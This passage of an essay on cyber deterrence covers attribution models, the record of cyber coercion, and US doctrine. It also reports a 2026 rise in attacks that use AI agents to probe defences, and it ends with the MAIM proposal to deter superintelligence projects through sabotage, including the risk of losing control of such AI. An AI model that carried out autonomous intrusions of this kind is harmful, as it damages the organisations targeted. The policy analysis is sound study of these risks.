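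A simplified version with two suspects, A and B, and invented numbers shows how one can hide behind the other. Both have the same number of opportunities to attack. The gain from each opportunity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and a suspect loses 20 if punished. The victim notices every attack and has no false alarms, but its forensic evidence points to the right suspect only three times in four. Its willingness to risk punishing the wrong suspect varies, so it punishes each suspect with a probability equal to the probability it assigns to that suspect's guilt.

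At first A and B attack equally often, so before looking at the evidence the victim thinks each is 50 percent likely to be guilty. Bayes' rule gives its belief after the evidence points to B:

(0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 75 percent.

If the evidence points to A, the same rule gives a 25 percent chance that B is guilty. When B attacks, its chance of punishment is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 percent, and its expected loss is 12.5. It attacks only when the gain exceeds 12.5, which happens in 37.5 percent of its opportunities. A makes the same calculation.

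Now suppose a new government in A stops caring about retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. For every eight attacks by A there are now three by B, so B's share of suspicion before any evidence is 3/11, or 27 percent. Evidence that points to B now gives

(0.75 × 3/11) / (0.75 × 3/11 + 0.25 × 8/11) = 53 percent.

| | Before | When A turns aggressive | After B adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of B before any evidence | 50% | 27% | 34% |
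| If the evidence points to B | 75% | 53% | 60% |
| If the evidence points to A | 25% | 11% | 15% |
| B's chance of punishment for its own attack | 62.5% | 42% | 49% |
| B's expected loss from attacking | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Share of opportunities in which B attacks | 37.5% | 37.5% | 51% |

The middle column shows B's position before it reacts. Because its expected loss has fallen to 8.5, B starts attacking more often, and suspicion partly recovers, settling at 51 percent. The threat no longer deters B from an attack worth 10, although the evidence and the punishment have not changed.

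Baliga and colleagues prove the general result that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and those that become less suspect usually attack more. The spiral eventually stops because suspicion is relative. If every attacker attacked twice as often, each would be at least as suspect as before, so none would gain cover. The model therefore has only one equilibrium. Many models of crime waves have more than one, because more crime overwhelms the police, and a city can go from low to high crime without any change in its residents.

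The result is an argument against dealing with each rival separately. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy concentrated on Russia and China. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that if his first instinct after every cyber attack were to retaliate against those two, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. An attacker choosing whom to imitate should pick a state that is already aggressive. It should also prefer one whose attacks are normally easy to identify, because evidence against such a state is more convincing. The possibility of imitation may also have helped China. The United States was reluctant to retaliate for intrusions it traced to Chinese addresses, such as the Titan Rain campaign in the early 2000s, partly because someone else might have made China appear responsible, as Kellogg Insight explains in *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*.

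Both this model and the example assume that the victim has a complete list of suspects. The teenagers of 1998 were probably on nobody's list, and Bayes' rule can never raise suspicion of someone whom the victim has ruled out from the start. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an actor that wants to survive has located one neighbour and must decide whether to strike it without knowing who else is nearby. The choice that is best if nobody else intervenes is guaranteed to remain best, in expectation, only if the chance of intervention is below a certain limit. If the actor assumes nothing about the unseen parties, that limit is always below one half. A government considering retaliation faces a similar uncertainty about who else might be involved, although Dam's model isn't about attribution.

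### When better detection makes deterrence worse

Detecting more attacks can backfire on the victim, as an example from Baliga and colleagues shows. In the example, Iran is the victim, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who is guilty. It misses a third of the attacks by each country. The Israeli attacks it detects always look Israeli, while half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Saudi and half look Israeli. Israel attacks in 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 percent. A Saudi-looking attack is therefore certainly Saudi, and an Israeli-looking one is Israeli with a probability of 16/21, or 76 percent, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

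Iran then improves its sensors and detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. The chance that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi falls from 100 to 38 percent, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia, no longer deterred, attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to 62 percent, and Iran stops retaliating for those as well. Both countries now attack whenever they can, and Iran retaliates against neither, even though it detects more attacks than before.

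Greater certainty about a single suspect can also leave a victim worse off. Suppose the United States gets a warning in three quarters of North Korean attacks, but also in a quarter of the periods when there is no attack. It will retaliate if it is at least 50 percent sure, and in equilibrium North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in a quarter of all attacks, and in those cases they are certain. But a warning without the code is now more likely to be a false alarm. If North Korea kept attacking at the old rate, the United States would be only 40 percent sure after such a warning and would not retaliate. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until it attacks a third of the time and these warnings again justify some retaliation.

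Both examples assume that the attackers know how well the victim can identify them. If they didn't, better information could only help the victim. In the model, some improvements always help even if the attackers know about them, such as reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose source is clear. Iran's mistake was to detect more attacks without being able to tell who was behind them.

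The victim also decides whether to retaliate only after each attack, when it is too late to deter that attack. If it could commit in advance, it would promise to retaliate more readily after some kinds of evidence, and every attacker would attack less. But it might promise to retaliate less often when the evidence is ambiguous, because with fewer real attacks, a larger share of ambiguous warnings would be false alarms. This is the problem with Crosston's proposal to retaliate on mere suspicion. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article by Baliga and his co-authors for a wider audience, recommends acting aggressively when the information is good and accepting that the United States cannot answer every attack. The victim should aim its extra threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

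In the model, giving the victim a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can, because the victim may be tempted to use it when a harsher response would have deterred more. Baliga and colleagues see this as some support for the American policy, announced in 2018, of allowing a nuclear response to a devastating cyber attack. The support is thin because they assume that the victim always gains by retaliating against a known culprit, which critics of nuclear threats doubted, and they acknowledge leaving out the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

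### A defender that cannot prove its strength

In these models attackers know how much retaliation would hurt, but in practice they often don't, because a government that demonstrates a cyber weapon may no longer be able to use it. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, asked whether a defender could still deter attackers by making claims that nobody can check.

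Chance first makes the defender strong or weak, and only the defender knows which. The defender then announces that it is strong or weak. The announcement can be false and doesn't directly affect either side's payoffs. A single potential attacker hears it and decides whether to attack. The defender then either gets an alarm or doesn't. An alarm is more likely after an attack, but false alarms and missed attacks happen. Finally, the defender decides whether to retaliate. Retaliation hurts the attacker more, and benefits the defender more, when the defender is strong than when it is weak.

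Defenders cannot always be honest in equilibrium, because if attackers believed every announcement, a weak defender might gain by claiming to be strong, or in some cases a strong one by claiming to be weak. There is always an equilibrium in which the attacker ignores the announcement. For some costs and probabilities, there is also one in which a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes admits its weakness, so announcements carry a little information.

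Attacks never stop completely. If they did, the defender would know that every alarm was false and would never retaliate, so attacking would be safe. But talk can make attacks less likely. In an example from *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), an earlier version of the article, the chance of attack is 77.2 percent in an equilibrium where the attacker ignores the announcement and 71.5 percent in one where the announcement carries some information.

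The reduction comes from making it safer for the attacker to hold back, not from frightening it. The formulas in that version imply that the attacker attacks 87 percent of the time after the defender claims to be strong, but only 41 percent of the time after the defender admits to being weak. A defender that has claimed to be strong retaliates whether or not it gets an alarm, which recreates the assurance problem because the attacker gains no protection by holding back. After the defender admits weakness, holding back cuts the chance of punishment from 65 to 37 percent. The equilibrium is a doubtful guide to policy, because few governments would always retaliate, even with no sign of an attack.

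Welburn and colleagues also found cases of what they call "anti-deterrence", in which the defender gains by encouraging attacks. In their example, the chance of attack rises from 26 to 73 percent, but the defender is better off on average, though only by about 1 percent of the damage from one attack. It gains because retaliation is less often a mistake when attacks are frequent, and because its announcements lead the attacker to attack more often when the defender is strong and benefits most from retaliating. The result depends on the assumption that a strong defender recovers 90 percent of its loss by retaliating, but a country with a wrecked power grid would not recover that much.

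### Large attacks are easier to trace

Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that pessimists about cyber deterrence were generalising from the wrong attacks. Many small intrusions go unpunished, but they are weak evidence about attacks on the most valuable targets. After a major attack, the victim will spend far more on finding the culprit and will accept greater losses and risks to punish it. A major attack is also harder to hide, because it takes more preparation and gives the attackers more chances to make a revealing mistake. According to Edwards and colleagues, Lindsay concluded that deterrence is effective for high-value targets and that defence is the better investment for the rest.

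If each step of an operation has an independent 5 percent chance of leaving decisive evidence, an attack with five steps exposes its author 23 percent of the time, and one with fifty steps does so 92 percent of the time. Good evidence also makes it harder for an attacker to hide among other suspects. In the two-suspect example, suppose the evidence points to the right suspect 99 percent of the time instead of 75. B then attacks in 2 percent of its opportunities at first, and in about 10 percent once A has turned aggressive and B has adjusted. With the weaker evidence, that second figure was 51 percent. A still gives B some cover, but B is still punished for about 90 percent of its attacks.

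An attacker doesn't have to be certain of exposure to be deterred. Lin notes that an attacker can't be completely sure of remaining hidden, even though the victim is never completely sure who attacked it. An attacker that wants to force concessions also has to make a demand, which usually reveals whose interests it serves.

Lindsay's argument holds only if the expected punishment grows faster than the attack's value to the attacker, since bigger attacks are also worth more. Very destructive cyber attacks are rare, which is consistent with the argument, but they are also difficult, and most states may have had no reason to attempt one. Stuxnet is mixed evidence. It was large and elaborate, and researchers eventually found it on computers around the world, which led most observers to suspect the United States and Israel. But the prospect of exposure had not deterred its makers, and Iran did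 not immediately accuse them.

### Naming attackers in public

Governments later became more willing to say publicly whom they held responsible. This requires evidence that persuades outsiders, but the best evidence may be secret. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many security experts were sceptical until more evidence came out, some of it from the FBI. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, complained that scholars had given governments hardly any help in deciding when to make such accusations, and proposed a framework for doing so.

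American prosecutors charged Chinese military officers with hacking, and Presidents Obama and Xi addressed the issue when they met in 2015. In 2016 a security firm reported a steep fall in Chinese economic espionage, which Edwards and colleagues thought might show that China was vulnerable to exposure. But according to OODA Loop (2024), a technology news site, Chinese spying soon returned to its earlier scale, and neither the public accusations nor the criminal charges deterred it. Public attribution itself also became a source of dispute and increasingly harmed relations between the two countries, according to a joint collection of papers by Chinese researchers and the Carnegie Endowment.

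In this case the United States had named the attacker, so a lack of attribution cannot explain why deterrence failed. A better explanation, from The Blame Game, is that accusations do little to a state that isn't vulnerable to them. The record is still biased, because the public hears only about attacks that someone managed to trace, and a perfect imitation of a North Korean attack would be recorded as North Korean.

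A victim that knows who was responsible may still not know enough to choose a punishment. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* that the victim also has to work out what the intrusion did and what it was for, which takes longer and makes threats of punishment less attractive. Spies and saboteurs may enter a network in the same way, and the victim may not learn which it faced until much later.

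By 2025 many specialists saw identifying an attacker as less of an obstacle than deciding to respond. The Stimson Center (2025), an American research institute, said effective cyber deterrence depends mainly on political resolve. Private companies can help identify an attacker, but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) still described the effectiveness of cyber deterrence as contested.

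## Limited damage and unclear thresholds: the record of cyber coercion to 2026

Early proposals for cyber deterrence had almost no real cases to draw on. By 2016 rival states had carried out hundreds of known cyber operations against each other, and the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness had collected them in a dataset. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) used it to examine how often such operations had made a government give way.

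The dataset covers operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 that had some effect on foreign policy. A single operation may include thousands of separate incidents. Of the 272 operations, 148 were espionage and 89 were disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic. The other 35 were degradation, meaning attempts to damage or destroy part of the target's networks or what they control. An operation counted as a success if the target appeared to make a political concession because of it, even a temporary one. Only 11 operations, or 4 percent, succeeded. Most were years-long American counterespionage operations, usually against China or Russia. In all 11, the coercing state also used other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats.

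*Cyber Strategy*, the three scholars' 2018 book, reported a success rate of 5.7 percent across 192 episodes, a figure that its reviewer in Comment Central found misleading. That rate also amounts to 11 concessions, so the later rate is lower only because the list of operations is longer. A better reason to treat the rates with caution is that more than half of the operations on the longer list were espionage, and spies usually want information rather than a concession. But even if all 11 concessions came from the other 124 operations, the success rate would be only 9 percent.

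It is harder to say whether 9 percent is unusually low. War on the Rocks cites many studies showing that coercion routinely fails whatever the tool, so the figure would be more informative alongside a comparable one for sanctions or air strikes. The dataset also counts concessions by states, so it misses successful deterrence, which leaves no event to record.

Within a year, victims had answered 89 of the 272 operations with a cyber operation of their own. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and 25 of the remaining 35 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese operations. Victims sometimes used sanctions or criminal charges instead, and they rarely responded more severely than they had been attacked. Valeriano and Jensen concluded that cyber attacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset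 (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) extended the list to 429 incidents up to 2020, but its search was also more thorough, so the increase doesn't measure how much more often states were attacking.

### Why cyber attacks coerce poorly

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) assesses cyber attacks against the usual requirements of coercion: clarity, credibility, sufficient harm and assurance. It concludes that cyber attacks have little coercive power alone, though they can add to other kinds of pressure.

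Cyber operations have trouble with each requirement. A state that wants to make a clear demand has to say who is making it, but most operations are covert. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, 2018), a conference talk, describes the signals they send as typically ambiguous. Showing the weapon makes the threat more believable but may make the weapon useless. The damage is limited, and the attacker can't be sure of producing a particular effect on a particular target at the right time. A victim that finds an intruder in its network can't easily check that the intruder has left, so a promise to stop is hard to believe.

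American attacks on North Korea's missile programme show that a government can have the skill and will to act and still fall well short of its goal. Under President Obama, the United States tried to interfere with the command and guidance systems of North Korean missiles before or during test launches. According to Valeriano and Jensen, the attacks demonstrated American capability and did not lead to escalation, but they failed to stop the programme.

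Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much larger test. About an hour before it began, an attack that Western governments blamed on Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network that the Ukrainian military used. In December 2023 hackers knocked out service at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers. Valeriano argued from the start of the war that Russia had only tried to disrupt and spy, and that digital destruction does not replace conventional weapons. The first claim is a little too strong, since the satellite attack ruined so many modems. But neither attack made Ukraine give way, and Russia used missiles and drones when it wanted to wreck the power grid. Ukraine had years of preparation and a lot of foreign help, so a less prepared country might have suffered more.

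### Intrusions too small to punish

Most cyber operations fall well below the level of war. Pijpers and Arnold write in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence* of millions of intrusions a day into systems such as finance and healthcare, though nobody has yet carried out a catastrophic attack. A government that threatens to punish only serious attacks leaves rivals free to carry out lesser ones. If it threatens to punish every attack, it will either have to retaliate constantly or be seen to bluff.

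The Defense Science Board, which advises the American government, addressed this problem in *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017). The task force feared that many minor attacks would together subject the country to "death by 1,000 hacks". It classed Iran's flooding of Wall Street websites in 2012 and 2013 as an attack because it stopped systems from working. China's theft of commercial secrets and Russia's theft of emails during the 2016 election did not meet its definition, since the victims' computers kept working normally. The task force called these thefts "costly cyber intrusions" and wanted to deter them as well, but not ordinary espionage, which the United States considers legitimate and does extensively itself. This distinction was also unclear, because some people thought the theft of about 18 million records from the government's personnel office, revealed in 2015, was bad enough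 to deserve a strong response, although it was espionage.

A rival can exploit the threshold by spreading its campaign over many small intrusions. Suppose it carries out 50 intrusions that each do the victim 2 units of harm, and that retaliating would do the victim 5 units, because the victim may lose access to the rival's networks and start a wider conflict. A government that judges each intrusion separately never retaliates, and suffers 100 units of harm in total. It should instead consider how many later intrusions retaliation would prevent, since retaliating is worthwhile if it prevents three or more. The task force reasoned similarly when it asked the Pentagon to plan continuous campaigns instead of reacting to single events. But the record up to 2016 gives a government little reason to be confident that a cyber response will prevent any later intrusions.

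A victim that finds an intrusion also sometimes cannot tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. The HAVEX and BlackEnergy malware that investigators found in the American electricity grid could have been there to spy or to cause a blackout. If the victim punishes every such intrusion, the rival suffers the same punishment for spying as for preparing sabotage, so the threat gives it no reason to stop at spying. In the inequality pG < (q − r)C, with r now the chance of punishment for spying alone, q equals r and the right side is zero. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, and they believed it was preparing for sabotage during a crisis or war.

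The task force raised the possibility of the United States planting similar malware in rivals' grids to deter them from "pulling the trigger". This is close to Crosston's earlier idea of mutual debilitation and has the same weakness in a crisis. Each side could see large advantages and little risk in disabling the other's military systems first, because this kind of attack kills nobody directly and leaves no visible damage. A government that detected such an attack might conclude that war was about to begin and use its own weapons before it lost them.

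Libicki had thought cyber deterrence fairly safe from this danger, but the task force was less sure that the United States could still retaliate after an all-out attack by Russia or China. It recommended extra protection for a "thin line" of cyber, nuclear and conventional strike forces, in effect a second-strike capability.

The task force thought the United States could and should deny North Korea and Iran the ability to do catastrophic damage. Against Russia and China, it would have to rely mainly on threats of punishment, because their ability to attack would exceed US defenses for at least another decade. The punishment could include sanctions, prosecution and military force as well as cyberattacks, but a threat of massive retaliation for a limited attack was not believable against another nuclear power.

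### From threats to continuous operations

Three months later, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued that the government should replace deterrence rather than try to fix it. Harknett had already doubted in 1996 that threats against networks would deter. In C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), he said he was "fighting a paradigm".

Nuclear deterrence works when the two sides leave each other's territory alone. A threat can protect this peace because the peace already exists and any breach is obvious. *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2017) argues that connected networks put rivals in "constant contact", so there is no such peace to protect. It proposes "cyber persistence", which means continuously operating against rivals to gain advantages. The summary by IDA, an American defence research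 institute, contrasts this use of cyber operations with the threat of force on which deterrence depends.

Persistence was also meant to produce rules eventually. Lonergan (2022) explains that Fischerkeller expected rivals to learn through repeated contact what each would tolerate, and so reach an "agreed competition" without negotiating one. This would solve the threshold problem because nobody would have to define an attack in advance. But it would take many encounters, and one side might misjudge any of them.

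American policy moved in this direction in 2018. A secret 2012 directive had required officials from several agencies to examine any proposed offensive operation, consider whether other means would work better, and keep its effects nonlethal and limited. In April 2018, US Cyber Command published a vision statement calling for "persistent action" close to the source of attacks. That August, President Trump gave the military more freedom to begin offensive operations. The break with deterrence was incomplete, because Cyber Command still hoped its operations would deter aggression, partly by forcing rivals to spend more on defence.

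Valeriano and Jensen considered the new policy dangerous. Rivals had so far treated cyber operations mainly as a form of spying or a safer substitute for military action. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, for example, attackers flooded the websites of Turkish banks and government offices with traffic, which was far less harmful than a missile strike. A rival that discovered military hackers in its networks might assume they were preparing an attack. Valeriano and Jensen wanted the United States to repair its own systems, share intelligence and use only limited operations. Their data end in 2016, so they show that offensive operations achieved little under the old rules, but not what would happen under the new ones.

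*A new and better quiet option?*, an article written after the change, still found no escalation, but it makes a more basic criticism of persistence, which is that states are not in constant contact with every target. Persistence alone would not have reached Stuxnet's target, which was not connected to the internet. Secrecy matters at least as much as persistence. The article compares cyber operations to Cold War subversion, in which Soviet agents planned to sabotage Western utilities. Such operations can slowly weaken a rival, but they need great resources and often fail.

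By 2023 the Pentagon had accepted much of the case against relying on cyber threats. Its Cyber Strategy that year said that cyber capabilities kept in reserve or used alone do little to deter, and that they work best with other instruments of national power. *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (Lonergan 2021) had argued that, because deterrence by punishment had failed, governments should instead deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed.

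### The catastrophe that has not happened

Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, thought the critics had defined deterrence too narrowly. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017), he complained that people thought of deterrence in terms of Cold War massive retaliation. He listed four ways to discourage an attack: punishment, denial, economic entanglement and norms. Entanglement means that an attacker would also harm itself, as China would if it crippled the American economy, on which its own exports depend. Norms discourage an attack because violating them damages the attacker's reputation, even if the victim does not respond.

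On this view, deterrence can work without stopping every intrusion or identifying the culprit with certainty. Nye (2015) had already argued that attribution is a matter of degree and is often good enough to deter.

Nye's definition is useful to a government that wants fewer attacks and doesn't mind why they stop. It gives less support to the original proposals, which depended on the threat of cyber attack. China may leave American banks alone because it holds American assets, and it would have that reason even if the United States had no cyber weapons. Nye also quotes Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, who thought the United States should probably be deterred from starting a large cyber war because it depends so heavily on networks. If they are right, cyber threats work best against the United States, which has done the most to develop them.

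Officials had warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s, and in 2012 Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, said hackers could shut down power across large parts of the United States. Nobody has done so, but this is evidence for deterrence only to the extent that such an attack would have been likely without it.

Suppose an observer starts out 50 percent confident that deterrence has been working, and that if it has, the chance of such a long quiet period is 95 percent. If some state would almost certainly have attacked without deterrence, leaving only a 10 percent chance of quiet, the observer's confidence should rise to 90 percent. But if these attacks are so difficult, or so rarely useful, that the chance of quiet without deterrence was 80 percent, confidence should rise only to 54 percent.

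*A new and better quiet option?* supports the second case, attributing the absence of strategic cyber strikes to operational limits and finding little evidence that deterrence explains it. The war in Ukraine also supports it. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities, so it had little reason to fear Ukrainian retaliation for a cyber attack, yet its cyber attacks did far less damage than its missiles. Russia may have held back against NATO countries for fear of their response, but that response could have involved conventional or nuclear forces as well as cyber attacks.

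### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers were using software originally built to test an organisation's defences. Its AI agents search for weaknesses and learn immediately from failed attempts. The attackers ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illicit resellers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that private security companies were tracking the rise too. Some attackers had so much success that they could not keep up. When one American company tried to give in to its attackers' demands, it received the reply that TechRadar used as the title of *We are too busy currently*.

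The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers could now find a forgotten password or key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The effectiveness of good security practice favours denial over punishment, although one of the agency's technical chiefs expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet reliable.

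Cyberattacks become harder to punish as more people gain the means to carry them out. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the most prominent of the new tools. Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October. If many suspects use the same tool, finding it is weak evidence of who was responsible. The tools are easy to detect for now because they generate a lot of noticeable network activity, but the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

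It is less clear how often governments are behind serious attacks. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said most nationally significant incidents now came from hostile states. Four a week would be about 200 a year, but the agency's annual review counted only 80 in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. In the review, the agency still expected repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or another hostile state.

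## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

Cyber attacks have rarely made a government give way, but a few have slowed a project the attacker feared, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed using this kind of sabotage as a threat. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

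They were partly arguing against a Manhattan Project for general AI, which a congressional commission had recommended in late 2024 (Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026). Its supporters hoped that the United States would pull far ahead, build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks thought China was by then too close behind for anyone to count on a large lead. The paper also rejects both leaving AI developers to do as they like and a worldwide halt, which either side could break. It proposes a "multipolar" strategy, in which several powers go on developing AI but none tries to get superintelligence alone.

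The idea of stopping AI projects by force predates MAIM. MIRI recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in TIME in 2023, called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI and said participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted force to uphold an agreement, whereas under MAIM the threat of force comes first and agreements may follow.

### Why no state would dare to try

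A state about to get superintelligence could threaten its rivals in two ways. If it keeps control of the AI, it could develop new weapons far faster than anyone else. In an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks mentioned AI that finds hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or designs a missile defence that works. Either could take away a rival's second strike and so make a disarming attack worth attempting. If the state loses control, every country is in danger, including its allies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* infers that other states would have reason to sabotage the project in both cases.

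A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would face the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such a promise by the United States would not reassure Russia. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether the United States could make its promise binding by building AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks the creation of any AI without this safeguard. He doubts that the United States would agree to constrain itself so much.

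A small lead in AI would not threaten anyone's survival if it stayed small, but *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that it could grow through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly gains 100,000 artificial ones, each working 100 times as fast as a human. In theory, they would do the work of ten million people. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers also need computers to run their experiments, but even a much smaller gain could turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in ability.

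The rival states need not be sure of any of this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says it is deeply uncertain whether powerful AI could give one country lasting dominance, but that foreign governments might be extremely concerned anyway. The premise is about what governments will fear, so it could hold even if the fear were mistaken.

Rivals must also be able to detect a dangerous project early. Hendrycks pointed out that satellites would detect a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Satellite images don't show what a data centre's computers are doing, so the argument also depends on spying. Hendrycks thought this would be easy, and described American AI companies as "basically an open book".

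Rivals must also be able to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, building such a centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. A state with little chance of winning the race, such as Russia, might still be able to stop the state in the lead.

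*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the cyber attacks on Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states will sabotage a rival's weapons programme when they are frightened enough. But they are poor examples of deterrence, because Iran and North Korea continued their programmes.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence must expect rivals to disable its project before it is finished, and so has little reason to make an open bid. This conclusion also depends on an assumption about what happens after an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney make explicit in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. In their example, the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. For deterrence to work, China must prefer the risk of war to American domination,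 and the United States must prefer a slowdown to war.

The following payoffs are invented, but they show how the argument works.

| Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tries to build superintelligence alone | 0 | 0 |
| The United States builds it and China does not interfere | 10 | −50 |
| China sabotages the project and the United States gives it up | −2 | −1 |
| China sabotages the project, the United States retaliates, and war follows | −100 | −100 |

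The game is solved backward from the last decision. After an act of sabotage, the United States does better by giving up the project than by going to war (−2 against −100). China can foresee this, so it does better by sabotaging the project than by accepting domination (−1 against −50). The United States can foresee the sabotage, so it does not start the project (0 against −2), and China never has to act.

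China might not be sure that the United States would give up. If it puts the chance of war at e, sabotage is worth −1 − 99e to China, which is better than the −50 from domination as long as e is below about 49 percent. If domination were worth −20 to China instead of −50, the limit would fall to about 19 percent. So the more a state fears domination, the more believable its threat of sabotage is.

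MAIM would still allow most work on AI. Hendrycks expects the great powers to go on competing in AI chips, robots and drones. He suggests drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, for example thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He and Khoja hope that deterrence would delay attempts at superintelligence for some years, until states had arrangements they could verify more reliably.

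### From espionage to open hostilities

Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". They arrange the possible responses in a ladder, so that a state can begin with mild measures and go further only if those fail.

| Response | What it is for | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learning what the project is doing and how far it has got | None by itself |
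| Covert sabotage | Slowing or spoiling the project without revealing who did it | Denial |
| Open cyber attack | Visibly disrupting the project | Denial |
| Physical strike on data centres | Destroying the means to continue | Mainly denial |
| Wider hostilities, or threats against assets unrelated to AI | Making the state pay for continuing | Mainly punishment |

"Superintelligence Strategy" says that physical strikes are probably unnecessary, but predicts that some leaders will consider them if milder measures fail. MIRI explains that an escalation ladder gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild response is enough. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes the use of nuclear weapons, but he thinks China is much less likely to take the extreme steps than the mild ones.

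The lower steps work by denial. The earlier inequality for deterrence, pG < (q − r)C, left out the cost of the act itself, but that matters here because the state would lose its investment. If K is the cost of the project, the state holds back when

pG < K + (q − r)C.

Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and that its project costs 10 and has an even chance of success if nobody interferes. The expected gain is 50, so the project is well worth starting. If rivals can stop nine out of ten projects that would otherwise succeed, the chance of success falls to 5 percent and the expected gain to 5, which is less than the cost, so denial is enough to deter the state. If rivals can stop only seven out of ten, the expected gain is 15, and the state goes ahead unless it also expects a punishment of more than 5. Actions at the top of the ladder could supply that punishment, but at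 a much greater risk of war.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay that accompanied the paper, describes the threat as one of retaliation, which a dangerous project "will provoke". Hendrycks and Khoja later described it more exactly as preemption, because the attacks would respond to a project that had not yet harmed anyone. They add that the victim need not know who attacked, because the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent regardless of who causes the loss.

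*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states develop better cyber attacks mainly so that they don't have to use missiles. A cyber attack is less likely to kill anyone, and a government that wants to avoid a war can more easily play it down. It is therefore less likely to start a war, which makes the threat to use it easier to believe. In the game above, China would not dare to sabotage the American project with a missile strike if it thought the strike had a 60 percent chance of starting a war, but it would use an equally effective cyber attack that had a 20 percent chance.

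*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the situation as dangerously unstable if AI projects became so resistant to cyber attack and other sabotage that only the threat of missiles would be left. TIME's essay therefore asks the United States to expand both its cyber attack capabilities and its surveillance of rival AI programmes.

### Keeping the projects vulnerable

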